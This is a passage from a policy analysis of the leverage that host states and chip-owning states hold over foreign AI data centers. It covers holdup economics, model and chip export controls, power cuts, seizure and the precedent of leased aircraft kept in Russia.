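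This decay protects the owner from the host, but it also makes the owner's promise less reliable. In the earlier worked example, the owner had a reason to cut off the host once the cluster was worth less than 5, which happens here after two and a half years. The host's power plants and transmission lines last much longer than four years. Each time the chips need replacing, the host has expensive infrastructure that depends on American export licences, and the US government can ask for something new before it grants them.

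The host has the most power when new chips arrive, and the owner state has the most when they wear out, so the obsolescing bargain does not simply reverse for compute. The host's share can still rise when equipment is short-lived, as it does in Thomas and Worrall's model when equipment lasts only a year.

Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical companies split up their investments, even where this made little engineering sense, so that they would have more to offer when host governments pressed them. They also describe a Canadian tar sands project, which Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," one executive said. Stargate UAE's phases might serve the same purpose, but the time needed to build the site and supply its power could be enough to explain them.

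### What could a host extract from one data center?

In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data center in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, including its estimated value after the twelve years modeled. The model assumes that the chips are replaced every four years and rented out 70% of the time, at an initial price of $10 an hour. Future income is discounted at about 6% a year.

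Before construction, competition limits what a host can charge. In the model, a data center in the UAE is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States, leaving aside the effects of the 2026 war. If the operator could build in either country, the UAE could charge about $350 million extra before the operator preferred to build at home. After construction, the operator has to compare the host's demands with the cost of leaving.

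The table below estimates that cost and several smaller demands. It applies mostly American figures to a foreign data center, and the last three rows are extrapolated from the model.

| What the host does | Cost to the operator | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the electricity price | $441 million | The higher price lasts for the data center's whole life |
| Cancels a 20-year tax holiday like India's | More than $500 million | The operator qualified for it and loses it at the start |
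| Takes 5% of revenue | About $850 million | A 5% fall in revenue hurts as much as a 5% rise helps |
| Threatens a three-month shutdown | Up to $570 million | The chips are new, the sales are lost for good and idle chips use no power |
| Demands as much as it can without driving the operator out | About $3 billion | The chips can leave, but moving them costs a year's sales and all spending on the site |

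The $3 billion is the value of abandoned property plus a year of lost sales. At Stargate UAE's projected cost per megawatt, a 100-megawatt data center would cost $3.8 billion, and about 20% of that, or $760 million, would go on buildings, electrical systems and other things that the operator would leave behind. A year without sales would cost another $2.3 billion, after subtracting the electricity saved. The estimate ignores transport, damage and taxes. It also assumes that another site is ready within a year, although a typical American project takes two. Even so, the host could demand almost nine times as much after construction as before. If the figures grew in proportion, the operator of a one-gigawatt campus would have about $30 billion at risk.

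If the host stopped the chips from leaving, the operator would have to either run them there or abandon them. It would keep running them as long as it received slightly more than its running costs, so the host could take nearly all the remaining revenue. Four years' revenue at the opening rate would be $9.6 billion, but actual revenue would be lower because older chips rent for less. The host could do this only once, since no operator would buy new chips on such terms.

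These are the most a host could get, and the actual payment would depend on how well each side could cope with a shutdown. An operator with spare capacity elsewhere could move some of its customers there. *The Landlord Question*, Marks's analysis of Saudi Arabia's AI plans, describes inference as easy to move and sensitive to price, but Marks expects training to tie customers to a site for longer. Marks compares the Saudi state to a landlord and thinks it has a stronger hold over its tenants than an oil exporter has over its customers, because data, model weights and customer relationships are all on its property.

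Raising electricity prices gives a host state little leverage. Marks cites Saudi prices of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for cloud computing, compared with about 9 cents for American industry. If Saudi Arabia raised its price to the American level, a 100-megawatt data center running constantly would cost about $37 million more a year to power. That is only 1.5% of its revenue at full capacity, which would be nearly $2.4 billion. A host would have to raise the American price in the model almost eightfold to extract $3 billion through electricity alone. Cutting off the power is a much more serious threat because it would stop all sales.

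Marks cites a Saudi research center's estimate that building and running a data center costs 30% less in Saudi Arabia than in the United States. Cheap electricity can explain only a small part of this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report an estimate that yearly depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill. Chips cost much the same everywhere, and halving the electricity price would save only about 6% of depreciation and electricity combined. If the rest of the advantage comes from cheap state finance or other subsidies, the host could withdraw that support too.

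A price rise can also have an innocent explanation. AI data centers could use as much as 11.6% of Saudi electricity by 2030, according to the high-growth forecast that Marks cites, and the state may then be unable to keep subsidizing them. An operator would struggle to tell whether the government was recovering its costs or exploiting its position. The publisher in Klein and colleagues' example could use the same ambiguity by claiming that business was bad and asking for a lower rent.

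### When do hosts break their promises?

Governments used to take foreign companies' property quite often. According to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up 4.4% of the value of foreign-owned companies in those countries. The count includes outright seizures, forced sales and contract renegotiations, but not cases where a government only raised taxes. Major expropriations became rare in the 1980s.

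To explain why some investors fare better than others in the same country, Johns and Wellhausen (2016) argue in *Under One Roof* that local business ties offer protection. If a government mistreats a foreign company, the company's suppliers and customers also suffer, so they have a reason to defend it. In their model, a host is more likely to break its promise if it could run the company's assets itself. Spreading the same amount of business over many partners also raises the risk, because each partner leaves the lobbying to the others.

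The first test of the idea used 94 arbitration cases that American companies filed against 38 governments between 2002 and 2012. The analysis compared the number of cases with the amount of American investment in each of about 120 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Countries with more American supply-chain trade had fewer cases relative to investment. If the analysis used natural logarithms, doubling this trade is associated with roughly 0.4 to 0.5 fewer cases per $1 billion of investment, compared with an average of 2.

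The evidence is weak, however. Three of the four estimates are statistically significant, but only at the lenient 10% level, and the models explain just 2% to 3% of the variation. One observation, Rwanda in 2010, is about 500 times the average. Arbitration cases are also a poor measure of holdup, because a company that pays has no reason to file one.

Johns and Wellhausen then surveyed American companies in Russia, contacting 703 people and receiving 56 responses (8%). Respondents rated on a four-point scale how much they worried about government actions that lowered the value of foreign investments or transferred ownership of them to the state. Companies that bought 1% to 24% of their supplies from Russian firms scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than companies that bought at least 75% from them. That is a big difference, but only seven companies were in the low-purchase group. The eight companies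 with no Russian suppliers were no more worried than the heavy buyers, although some of those eight may have had no suppliers at all.

The survey gives some support to the idea that hosts leave alone investments they cannot run themselves. Companies in industries where foreign firms held at least half the Russian market scored 0.8 to 1.3 points lower on worry about mistreatment. The size of a company's investment made no clear difference. All these answers measure worry rather than actual mistreatment, and companies that already felt safe may have been more willing to rely on Russian suppliers.

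By this logic, an AI data center gets fairly little protection from its local suppliers. Most of its cost is imported equipment, and its main local supplier is often a state-controlled power company that could sell to whoever took over. Johns and Wellhausen describe a Turkish electricity company in Azerbaijan that lost its business in similar circumstances, while BP had many local suppliers, who helped protect it.

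Customers could protect the data center better. Johns and Wellhausen expect customers to lose less than suppliers when a government targets a company, but they add that the loss grows when substitutes are scarce. Banks and ministries that relied on an American model and had no good alternative would have a strong reason to object to a shutdown, but less reason to object to a special tax that left the service running. A powerful local partner such as G42 might also defend the project, unless it hoped to take over the operator's share.

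### Does reputation prevent holdup?

The main objection to predictions of holdup is that a host that exploits one operator may deter the next. The strength of this objection depends on how much continued dealing is worth to the host. Suppose a host could extract $3 billion from a 100-megawatt data center but would then earn nothing more from it. If the host values next year's dollar at 90 cents, honoring the deal would have to earn it about $300 million a year to be worth as much, or about one-eighth of the data center's opening revenue. A host that earned less would need another reason to honor the deal, such as the hope of attracting more data centers.

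Investors avoid risky countries. *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017) finds that reducing expropriation risk by one standard deviation is associated with 72% more foreign investment. The risk of losing an investment outright matters more than conditions that only reduce its returns, so a host that only raises taxes may lose much less investment than one that seizes the site.

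Investors may also accept the risk if the host offers good enough terms. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments are more likely to expropriate mines and oil fields than other businesses. Yet these industries make up a larger share of foreign investment in countries that often expropriate, even though those countries don't depend more on natural resources. Hajzler attributes this to such governments selling mineral rights cheaply to compensate investors for the risk. Cheap power and fast permits could attract data centers to a risky host in the same way.

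Fear of losing investment has not made governments behave alike. Wellhausen (2012) finds extraordinary variation in how well they honor contracts with foreign firms. Johns and Wellhausen suggest that a bad reputation may not deter investors who expect very high returns, have not heard about earlier disputes, or think that a government that mistreated a company from another country or industry will treat them differently. High returns seem especially relevant to AI, given how much operators lose by waiting.

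In other respects, reputation should work better for compute than for most foreign investment. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so news of a dispute would travel quickly among them. The US government can also refuse export licences for the entire host country, even if some companies still want to invest there. Thomas and Worrall's investors could expect little such help, because the United States had been reluctant to punish expropriation.

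The United States used its main sanction, suspending aid, only once. A 1962 law required the president to suspend aid to governments that took American property and did not meet their legal obligations within six months. The United States applied the law to Sri Lanka in 1963, and the Sri Lankan government then nationalized almost all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost its aid. An all-or-nothing ban on chips could likewise stop deterring a host once it was imposed. A ban would also be a drastic response to a higher electricity price, so a host might get away with a series of modest demands, each too small to seem to justify one.

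Reputation also deters cheating less when one side expects the relationship to end. Klein and colleagues explain that a partner has nothing to lose by cheating in the last round. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody will trust anyone in the round before it either, and cooperation fails all the way back to the first round. A company can limit this problem by building a brand name it could sell, because cheating would lower the price, but a government cannot sell its reputation. A host could reach its last round if it decided its existing chips were good enough or found another supplier for the next generation.

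## What can host and owner each take away, and how soon would it hurt?

If the US government turned against a host state, that country could lose access to the newest American AI models within hours. The machines would decline more slowly once repairs and software updates stopped, and a ban on new chips might take a year or more to hurt. The host can also act quickly, because it controls the electricity. The harm to either side depends on how long the loss lasts and what that side could use instead.

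### Withdrawing AI models

The clearest evidence of how fast users can lose access to a model comes from June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the American AI developer Anthropic received a government order to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. It had no quick way to sort users by nationality and roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on July 1 that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

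Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks, while Anthropic thought the problem was minor. The episode shows that the US government can withdraw a model almost at once, but not that it would do so to punish a host, since no foreign government had broken a promise.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new regulation would need (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department also acted without a review by other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

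The department gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require licences when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

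It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export law, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked the power to regulate it. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

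The legal case is stronger for a model that runs in a foreign data center, because the developer has to copy the weights onto machines there. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control law. No standing rule lists them, because the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have listed them. But the department could send another letter, and that letter would stop a developer from shipping its next model to Abu Dhabi. Removing a model that was already there would be harder if a local company controlled the servers.

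In June, foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its American rivals. A host would lose these too if the US government sent letters to every American developer. It could then turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so nobody could take back a copy the host had stored.

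The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. A ministry that uses AI to summarize documents might barely notice the difference, but a cybersecurity agency could notice it immediately, because attackers with newer models may find flaws that its own model misses. Changing models also means adapting and testing any software built around the old one. A cautious host would do that work in advance and keep the replacement ready, much as Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear holdup to build standby facilities.

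Those preparations weaken the threat each time the owner state uses it. Fortune (2026) argues that the June order did lasting damage because it made customers realize that relying on American models for anything essential might be unwise. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the dispute quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

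The order also weakened the assurance a host needs that complying will protect its supplies, because it cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. In the earlier worked example, the host stopped being loyal once it thought the chance of losing its supplies despite complying was above one in six. An 18-day interruption does far less harm than a permanent loss, but it gives hosts a reason to raise their estimates of that chance.

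Later events made the rules harder to predict. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch only in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports that officials finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in early August but did not publish it. A host that has not seen the framework cannot be sure of meeting its conditions. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

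### Suspending cloud services

A country can also lose the ordinary software its offices run on. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest oil refinery. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that employees could not open their official email or the company data they needed for daily work. Microsoft restored the services on July 30. The refinery also cut its output around this time, but that was because it was short of fuel storage and ship owners wanted to end their contracts.

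Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff, which, according to Outlook Business, provided basic email but could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft. A host can replace a service more easily than the data stored in it. If the data were in a local data center, the host would at least have physical access to the disks, although it could not read encrypted files without the keys.

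Microsoft suspended service to Nayara, an Indian company, because the European Union had sanctioned it on July 18 over its Russian owners. The US government did not order the suspension. A host that relies on a multinational operator is therefore exposed to any government that can punish the operator, and good relations with Washington protect it only partly.

If the US government wanted to suspend cloud services itself, sanctions law might work better than export law. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But sanctions law exempts "informational materials", and the customer who challenged the June order argues that AI models qualify. Sanctions would also be a drastic step against a partner, because the United States usually reserves them for adversaries.

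### Stopping updates and repairs

A data center's chips keep running after its maintenance contract ends, and the operator will normally have some spare parts. Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, so the Commerce Department could use them to block parts, updates and technical help. Mayer Brown notes that the June letter covered transfers within a country as well as exports. A similar letter for hardware could stop an American company from moving spare parts between two sites in the same host state.

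The host would probably feel the loss of the operator's engineers first. Local staff may know how to replace a server but not how to fix a fault that affects thousands of linked chips. Missing updates would matter over the following months, as attackers found security holes that nobody had patched. Chip failures would take the longest to hurt. If, for illustration, 10% of the working chips failed each year and the host had no spares, 90% would still work after one year and 73% after three. Capacity could fall faster if network equipment also failed, or more slowly if staff reused parts from broken machines.

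The host might hire the operator's former staff or buy parts on the black market. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that smugglers divert AI chips to countries without permission to buy them, including China. A few hundred replacement chips would be much easier to smuggle than a new cluster.

Stopping repairs is also an awkward punishment when American companies own or use the machines. If OpenAI were running its models on the chips, it would suffer as the chips broke down. The punishment works best after a seizure, when the American side has already lost the site.

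### Refusing new chips

The owner state's strongest legal power, control over chip exports, is also the slowest to take effect. The US already requires licences to export advanced chips, so it can refuse or delay an application. It can also act against particular buyers without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has regularly used private "is informed" letters to restrict chip exports to China. These orders apply whether or not remote access counts as an export, because the chips physically cross a border.

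A halt in chip shipments would hurt a half-built campus soonest. If shipments to Stargate UAE stopped after the first 200 megawatts, the UAE would have to find another use for the remaining 800 megawatts of electricity planned for the first gigawatt. A finished data center could keep running its current chips for years, but if the rest of the world doubled its computing power every year and the host's stayed the same, the host's share would roughly halve each year.

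China is the obvious alternative supplier, but its chips would not be a direct replacement. Many are weaker, so a host would need more of them, and probably more electricity, to do the same work. Gulf states may be able to supply the electricity, but they would be competing with Chinese companies for the chips. Software written for Nvidia's chips would also need adapting.

A host that switched to Chinese suppliers would probably lose its American models too, because the US government would have little reason to let developers copy their newest weights into a data center that Chinese engineers maintained. The realistic substitute is therefore Chinese chips and open-weight models. These already work well enough to limit the damage of a cutoff, but they would leave the host behind countries with the best American equipment.

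The owner state may lose little by withholding chips from the host if other buyers are waiting. In the earlier example, the owner recovered half the value of the supplies it withheld, and it stayed loyal as long as the cluster was worth at least 5. If it could sell all those supplies elsewhere at the same price, the cluster would have to be worth at least 8 to keep it loyal. A global chip shortage therefore makes the host's supplies less secure, even if relations between the two governments are unchanged.

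### Can the owner track chips or switch them off?

Nvidia said in December 2025 that its chips have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking. It was announcing monitoring software that sends performance data from a customer's machines to an external cloud service, but only if the customer installs it. Nvidia had earlier argued that kill switches create a single point of failure that adversaries could exploit. It also has a commercial reason to object to them, because foreign governments may not want to buy chips that Washington can disable.

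Even without special hardware, an operator can remotely delete models, cancel passwords and refuse to provide encryption keys. But a host that planned a seizure would presumably disconnect the site from outside networks first.

Since May 2025, Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling by making companies verify where exported chips are. Under the House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, companies could do this through site inspections, certification by an American company that controls the chips, or electronic location checks. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that a later version calls only for "periodic" inspections, so anyone who knew the date could move the evidence beforehand. That version, which a House committee passed in March 2026,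 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. On November 18, when Rehman was writing, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the bill would lead to a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, claims that the bill explicitly forbids one. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A company could still add either feature voluntarily, and the clause would not stop Congress from requiring one in another law.

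Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how an electronic check would work. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. Because the signal cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, though it doesn't give the chip's exact location. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away, which would rule out China if the server were in Abu Dhabi.

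The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in an interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. CSET also considers electronic checks feasible, at a "non-trivial cost", and recommends physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

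These checks would do little to detect or stop a seizure. A host that seized a cluster could leave every chip where its licence allowed, and every chip would still pass. A chip's location also does not identify the customer who rents it. The checks would mainly help the owner state by making it harder for a host to buy smuggled chips after a ban, or to sell chips it had seized.

### What the host can take away

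The host can hurt the owner fastest by cutting off electricity. Backup generators can keep a data center running for a while, but the host can stop fuel deliveries too. A 100-megawatt data center would buy about $3.5 million of electricity a month at Saudi Arabia's electricity price for cloud computing. A shutdown would cost the operator up to $190 million a month, based on the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that upper figure, a state-owned power company would give up less than $2 in sales for every $100 the operator lost.

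That comparison leaves out any of the host's own banks and ministries that rely on the site. The host might spare them by reducing the site's power instead of cutting it off, which would force the operator to choose which work to stop. Power cuts are also easy to reverse if the equipment shuts down safely.

Withholding permits takes longer to hurt the operator but is easier to explain away. An official can find fault with a fire exit or ask for another environmental study without mentioning the real dispute. The operator may keep its current machines running while it waits for permission to open the next building. The delay puts the most pressure on a project built in phases, because the operator has already spent money on the next phase and wants to start earning from it.

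Courts can force the operator to act as well as stop it from acting. Brookings notes that even close allies may have laws that compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Courts can also become involved quickly. In Nayara's dispute with Microsoft, the Delhi High Court issued notice on a Monday and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls. Microsoft was also discussing the matter with the European Union, so the court may not have been the deciding factor. But a company with offices, customers and bank accounts in India has reason to take an Indian court seriously.

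If two governments give conflicting orders, the operator has to decide which one it would lose less by disobeying. An American company would usually have more to lose in the United States, but its local partner might have more to lose in the host state, which is one reason control of the servers matters so much.

A ban on taking the chips out of the country does no harm until the operator tries to leave, and the host gives up almost nothing by imposing it. But it strengthens every other threat, because the operator can no longer limit its losses by moving the chips. Customs officers can enforce the ban within a day, and the host can lift it just as quickly.

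Seizure takes longer to organize, but police could secure a data center in a few hours. The host would then face all the owner state's penalties at once, and returning the site later might not restore trust. A government could instead put the data center under "temporary" administration, which would bring most of the benefits of seizure and be easier to reverse.

The host may also break the agreement secretly, through theft. Brookings lists the theft of model weights and hidden access to AI systems among the risks of building abroad. A government that secretly copied a model could keep receiving chips and updates as long as nobody found out. Mutual hostages offer little protection here, because the owner state cannot punish a breach it does not know about. The same applies if it suspects theft but cannot tell whether the host's government or an outside hacker was responsible.

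### What is a seized cluster worth?

The earlier worked example assumed that the host could use 40% of a cluster's value after seizing it. This is how such a figure could arise. Suppose the operator expects revenue of 4, 3, 2 and 1 over the next four years, a total of 10, with revenue falling as the chips become outdated. The host seizes the cluster at the start and needs three months to get it working again. It loses 10% of the remaining chips each year after the first, and it can charge only half the normal price because many foreign customers leave. Its revenue over the four years would be about 4.0, or 40% of what the operator expected.

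| Change to the assumptions | Host's revenue |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| The cluster works from the first day | 4.5 |
| No chips fail | 4.5 |
| The restart takes a full year | 2.5 |
| The host can charge the normal price | 8.0 |

Customers matter more than spare parts in this calculation. A perfect supply of spares would add only 0.5, while keeping the normal price would double the host's revenue. Engineers matter too, because a slow restart wastes the chips' most valuable year. The calculation leaves out electricity, wages and interest, so the host's profit would be lower.

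In the earlier example, the host broke its promise once it could use more than half the cluster's value. It would reach that point if it could charge about 62% of the normal price. Losing customers would matter less to a host that needed the computing power for its own ministries or AI developers, since it would save what it would otherwise pay for it. The chips would therefore be most tempting to a host with its own AI industry, which is also the kind of host Williamson's reasoning suggests the owner should worry about.

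The model weights could add to the cluster's value for the host or be worthless. If the operator kept them encrypted and the host lacked the keys, the host would have to install an open-weight model. If the host obtained a working copy, it could keep using that version but would receive no improvements. It might also sell the weights or study them to help its own developers. These gains could continue after the cluster had worn out.

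A host that couldn't run the cluster might still find buyers for the chips. Large-scale smuggling shows that some customers will pay for chips they cannot buy legally. Location checks could lower the resale price, because a buyer in a banned country would have to stop them from revealing where the chips are. Chips that are easy to remove and resell are therefore a riskier hostage than equipment that only works as part of a larger system.

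### When would the owner state notice the loss?

Losing a single site could badly hurt OpenAI even if the United States as a whole could do without it. American companies probably run about 56% of the AI compute outside the United States and China, if investment value is a good guide. That is roughly 10% of the world total, while American law might reach 82%. Losing every American-operated site abroad would therefore remove about 12% of the compute that American law might reach. If American computing power doubled every year, growth would make up for the loss in a little over two months.

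No single host could cause a loss that large. A country with a quarter of the American-operated compute abroad would hold about 3% of the American total. These estimates use data from before the large Gulf deals, so the foreign share may rise. They also wrongly treat all compute as interchangeable.

Spare capacity determines whether a loss interrupts anyone's work. If a share u of all chips is busy and a host takes away a share s, the other chips can take over the work as long as s is no more than 1 − u. If 70% of chips were busy, the United States could lose up to 30% without reducing its total work. If 95% were busy, a loss of 12% would leave about 7% of the work undone. But the spare chips may belong to a competitor, and OpenAI could not simply move its customers onto Google's machines. Chips that are spare at other times may also be fully used during busy hours.

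A site's workload can matter more than its number of chips. A company can often move inference to another site if it has copies of the model and enough capacity there. Training is harder to move because it needs many closely linked chips at once. Developers who kept a recent copy of the partly trained model elsewhere would not have to start again, but they might wait months for another cluster of the same size. A delay to the leading American model could matter to the US government even if the site had only 2% or 3% of American compute.

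Some work matters to the American government from the start. According to Brookings, Iran's state media claimed that Iranian forces struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain in March 2026 because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not the claim is true, a host that could interrupt such work would have leverage over the American government itself. That leverage would be strongest if the work had to stay in the region or if secrecy rules limited which spare machines the military could use.

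Brookings argued in August 2026 that the danger could extend beyond individual sites. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign data centers, host states might gain "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. The paper compares this with advanced chip manufacturing, which companies concentrated in Taiwan because it was efficient, making the United States dependent on production there. Concentrating training clusters abroad could create a similar dependence and draw the United States into new commitments to defend them.

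Brookings calls the Taiwan analogy imperfect and doubts that AI data centers will become as concentrated as chip factories. It expects the risk to vary with the type of work, the operator's nationality and the host's relations with the United States. The paper sets out questions for later research and does not estimate how much foreign compute would be too much.

Epoch AI estimates that nearly three-quarters of AI compute is still in the United States, so it is hard to argue that the country now depends on foreign data centers in general. Washington would still have reason to worry, however, if one foreign campus trained a leading developer's best model. Companies would also need time to rebuild at home, where a typical project takes about two years.

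A host might also influence the US government through a company that operates compute there. A company with billions of dollars at risk abroad has a strong incentive to lobby Washington for whatever keeps its host satisfied, such as faster export licences. The host would not have to threaten the United States or make a public demand. This influence could appear long before the loss of a site would threaten national security, and ordinary measures of compute shares would not capture it.

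The losses would hurt the owner's side sooner. A power cut hurts the operator immediately, while a host that has prepared open-weight models can cope with the loss of American ones. Over the next two years, the operator can build elsewhere and the host's chips fall further behind. A host that wants a quick concession may therefore be in a strong position, but one that wants to keep a modern AI industry has more to fear from a long dispute. The table compares the main options, with any sums of money based on a 100-megawatt data center.

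| Action | Size of the loss | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to the one who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner state** | | | | |
| Withdraws the newest models | Some months of AI progress, if the host has open-weight models ready | Hours | Easy, but customers may not come back | Lost sales and trust |
| Suspends cloud services | Interrupted office work and inaccessible data | Hours to days | Easy if the data survives | Lost sales and possible lawsuits |
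| Stops updates and repairs | Growing security risks and fewer working chips | Days for staff, months or years for hardware | Partial, because some equipment will have failed | High if American companies still use the site |
| Refuses new chips | Idle power plants and increasingly outdated computing | Soon for an unfinished site, a year or more for a finished one | Easy in law, but new orders take time | Low if other buyers are waiting |
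| **Host state** | | | | |
| Cuts the power | Up to $190 million a month | Minutes to days, depending on backup fuel | Easy | Low, unless its own services rely on the site |
| Uses permits or courts | Anything from a short delay to forced changes in operations | Days to months | Usually easy | Low at first, higher if investors lose confidence |
| Stops the chips from leaving | Most of their remaining value, if the operator wants to leave | About a day | Easy | Low at first, higher if investors lose confidence |
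| Seizes the cluster | The whole site and perhaps the model weights | Hours to days | Difficult | Loss of American chips, models and future investment |
| Secretly copies the weights | The developer's exclusive control of the model | Possibly hours | Impossible | Little, unless the owner state finds out |

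## How have mutual hostages worked out in other industries and alliances?

No host state appears to have seized a foreign AI cluster, so evidence about how such arrangements break down has to come from other assets located in one country but owned or maintained from another. In four such cases, the arrangement broke down even though both sides had something to lose. Russian airlines flew leased Western aircraft, a Chinese company owned a Dutch chip maker, Iran paid for part of a French uranium plant, and the United States rented an air base in Kyrgyzstan.

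### Leased aircraft in Russia

Russia's airlines depended on planes that foreign companies owned. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the English judgment in the later insurance dispute, cites a Russian government plan that counted 1,160 passenger aircraft in April 2022, about 700 of them leased from abroad. Foreign-made aircraft handled about 95% of passenger traffic. Russia could seize the leasing companies' planes, but Western companies made the spare parts, foreign regulators certified many of the planes as safe to fly, and other countries could detain planes that landed there.

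Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and the United States restricted aircraft leasing and parts the same day. The European Union then banned the supply of aircraft to Russia, but gave lessors until March 28 to wind up existing leases. On February 26 AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland. That day Russia's transport ministry told the state-controlled Aeroflot group not to return any leased planes. Two days later it told other airlines it expected them to keep theirs while it worked out a legal solution.

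On March 5 the Russian aviation regulator advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered planes abroad, where other countries might detain them. It complained that airlines and passengers had become "tools and hostages of the political fight". The government banned aircraft exports from March 10, 18 days before the European deadline.

Withdrawing certification did little to ground the fleet. Bermuda, whose register listed many of the planes, suspended their airworthiness certificates on March 12. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let Russia's own regulator certify them. By March 22, according to the transport minister, Russia had put almost 800 aircraft on its own register and lost 78 that were abroad. The planes it kept could fly only within Russia and to friendly countries, but domestic flights had carried 87.5 million of the airlines' 111 million passengers in 2021.

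The loss of spare parts worked more slowly. When the government approved its plan in June 2022, it expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to stay in service until the end of 2025, which allowed for a loss of about 10% a year. The actual rate may have been different, but in June 2025 the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted that most of the aircraft in the London case were still in Russia and carrying passengers.

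Aviation Awards' *Court ruling reshapes risk outlook for aviation insurers* counted more than 500 jets still in Russia, worth $10 billion in total. The London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for over $4.5 billion, according to the High Court's *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), a summary of the judgment. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE should cost almost four times the value of all the stranded jets.

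Keeping the planes was expensive for Russia too. According to evidence at the trial before Butcher, the state provided about 245 billion roubles of support for airlines and their passengers in 2022, including subsidies for domestic flights, compensation for high fuel prices and refunds for cancelled trips. That was nearly three times the 87.8 billion roubles that the 27 leading passenger airlines made in profit that year, which was a record. Russia would have paid some of this support anyway, because it already subsidized regional routes and fuel prices had jumped for everyone.

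The lessors spent the next few years arguing with insurers, whose policies separated ordinary risks from war risks such as government confiscation. Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost their planes on March 10, 2022, because of the export ban, so the war-risk insurers had to pay. This limited AerCap's recovery because its war cover stopped at $1.2 billion. It could recover just over $1 billion of the roughly $2 billion it sought, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish aircraft leasing firm AerCap wins $1bn in insurance dispute*. It also negotiated settlements with Russian insurers.

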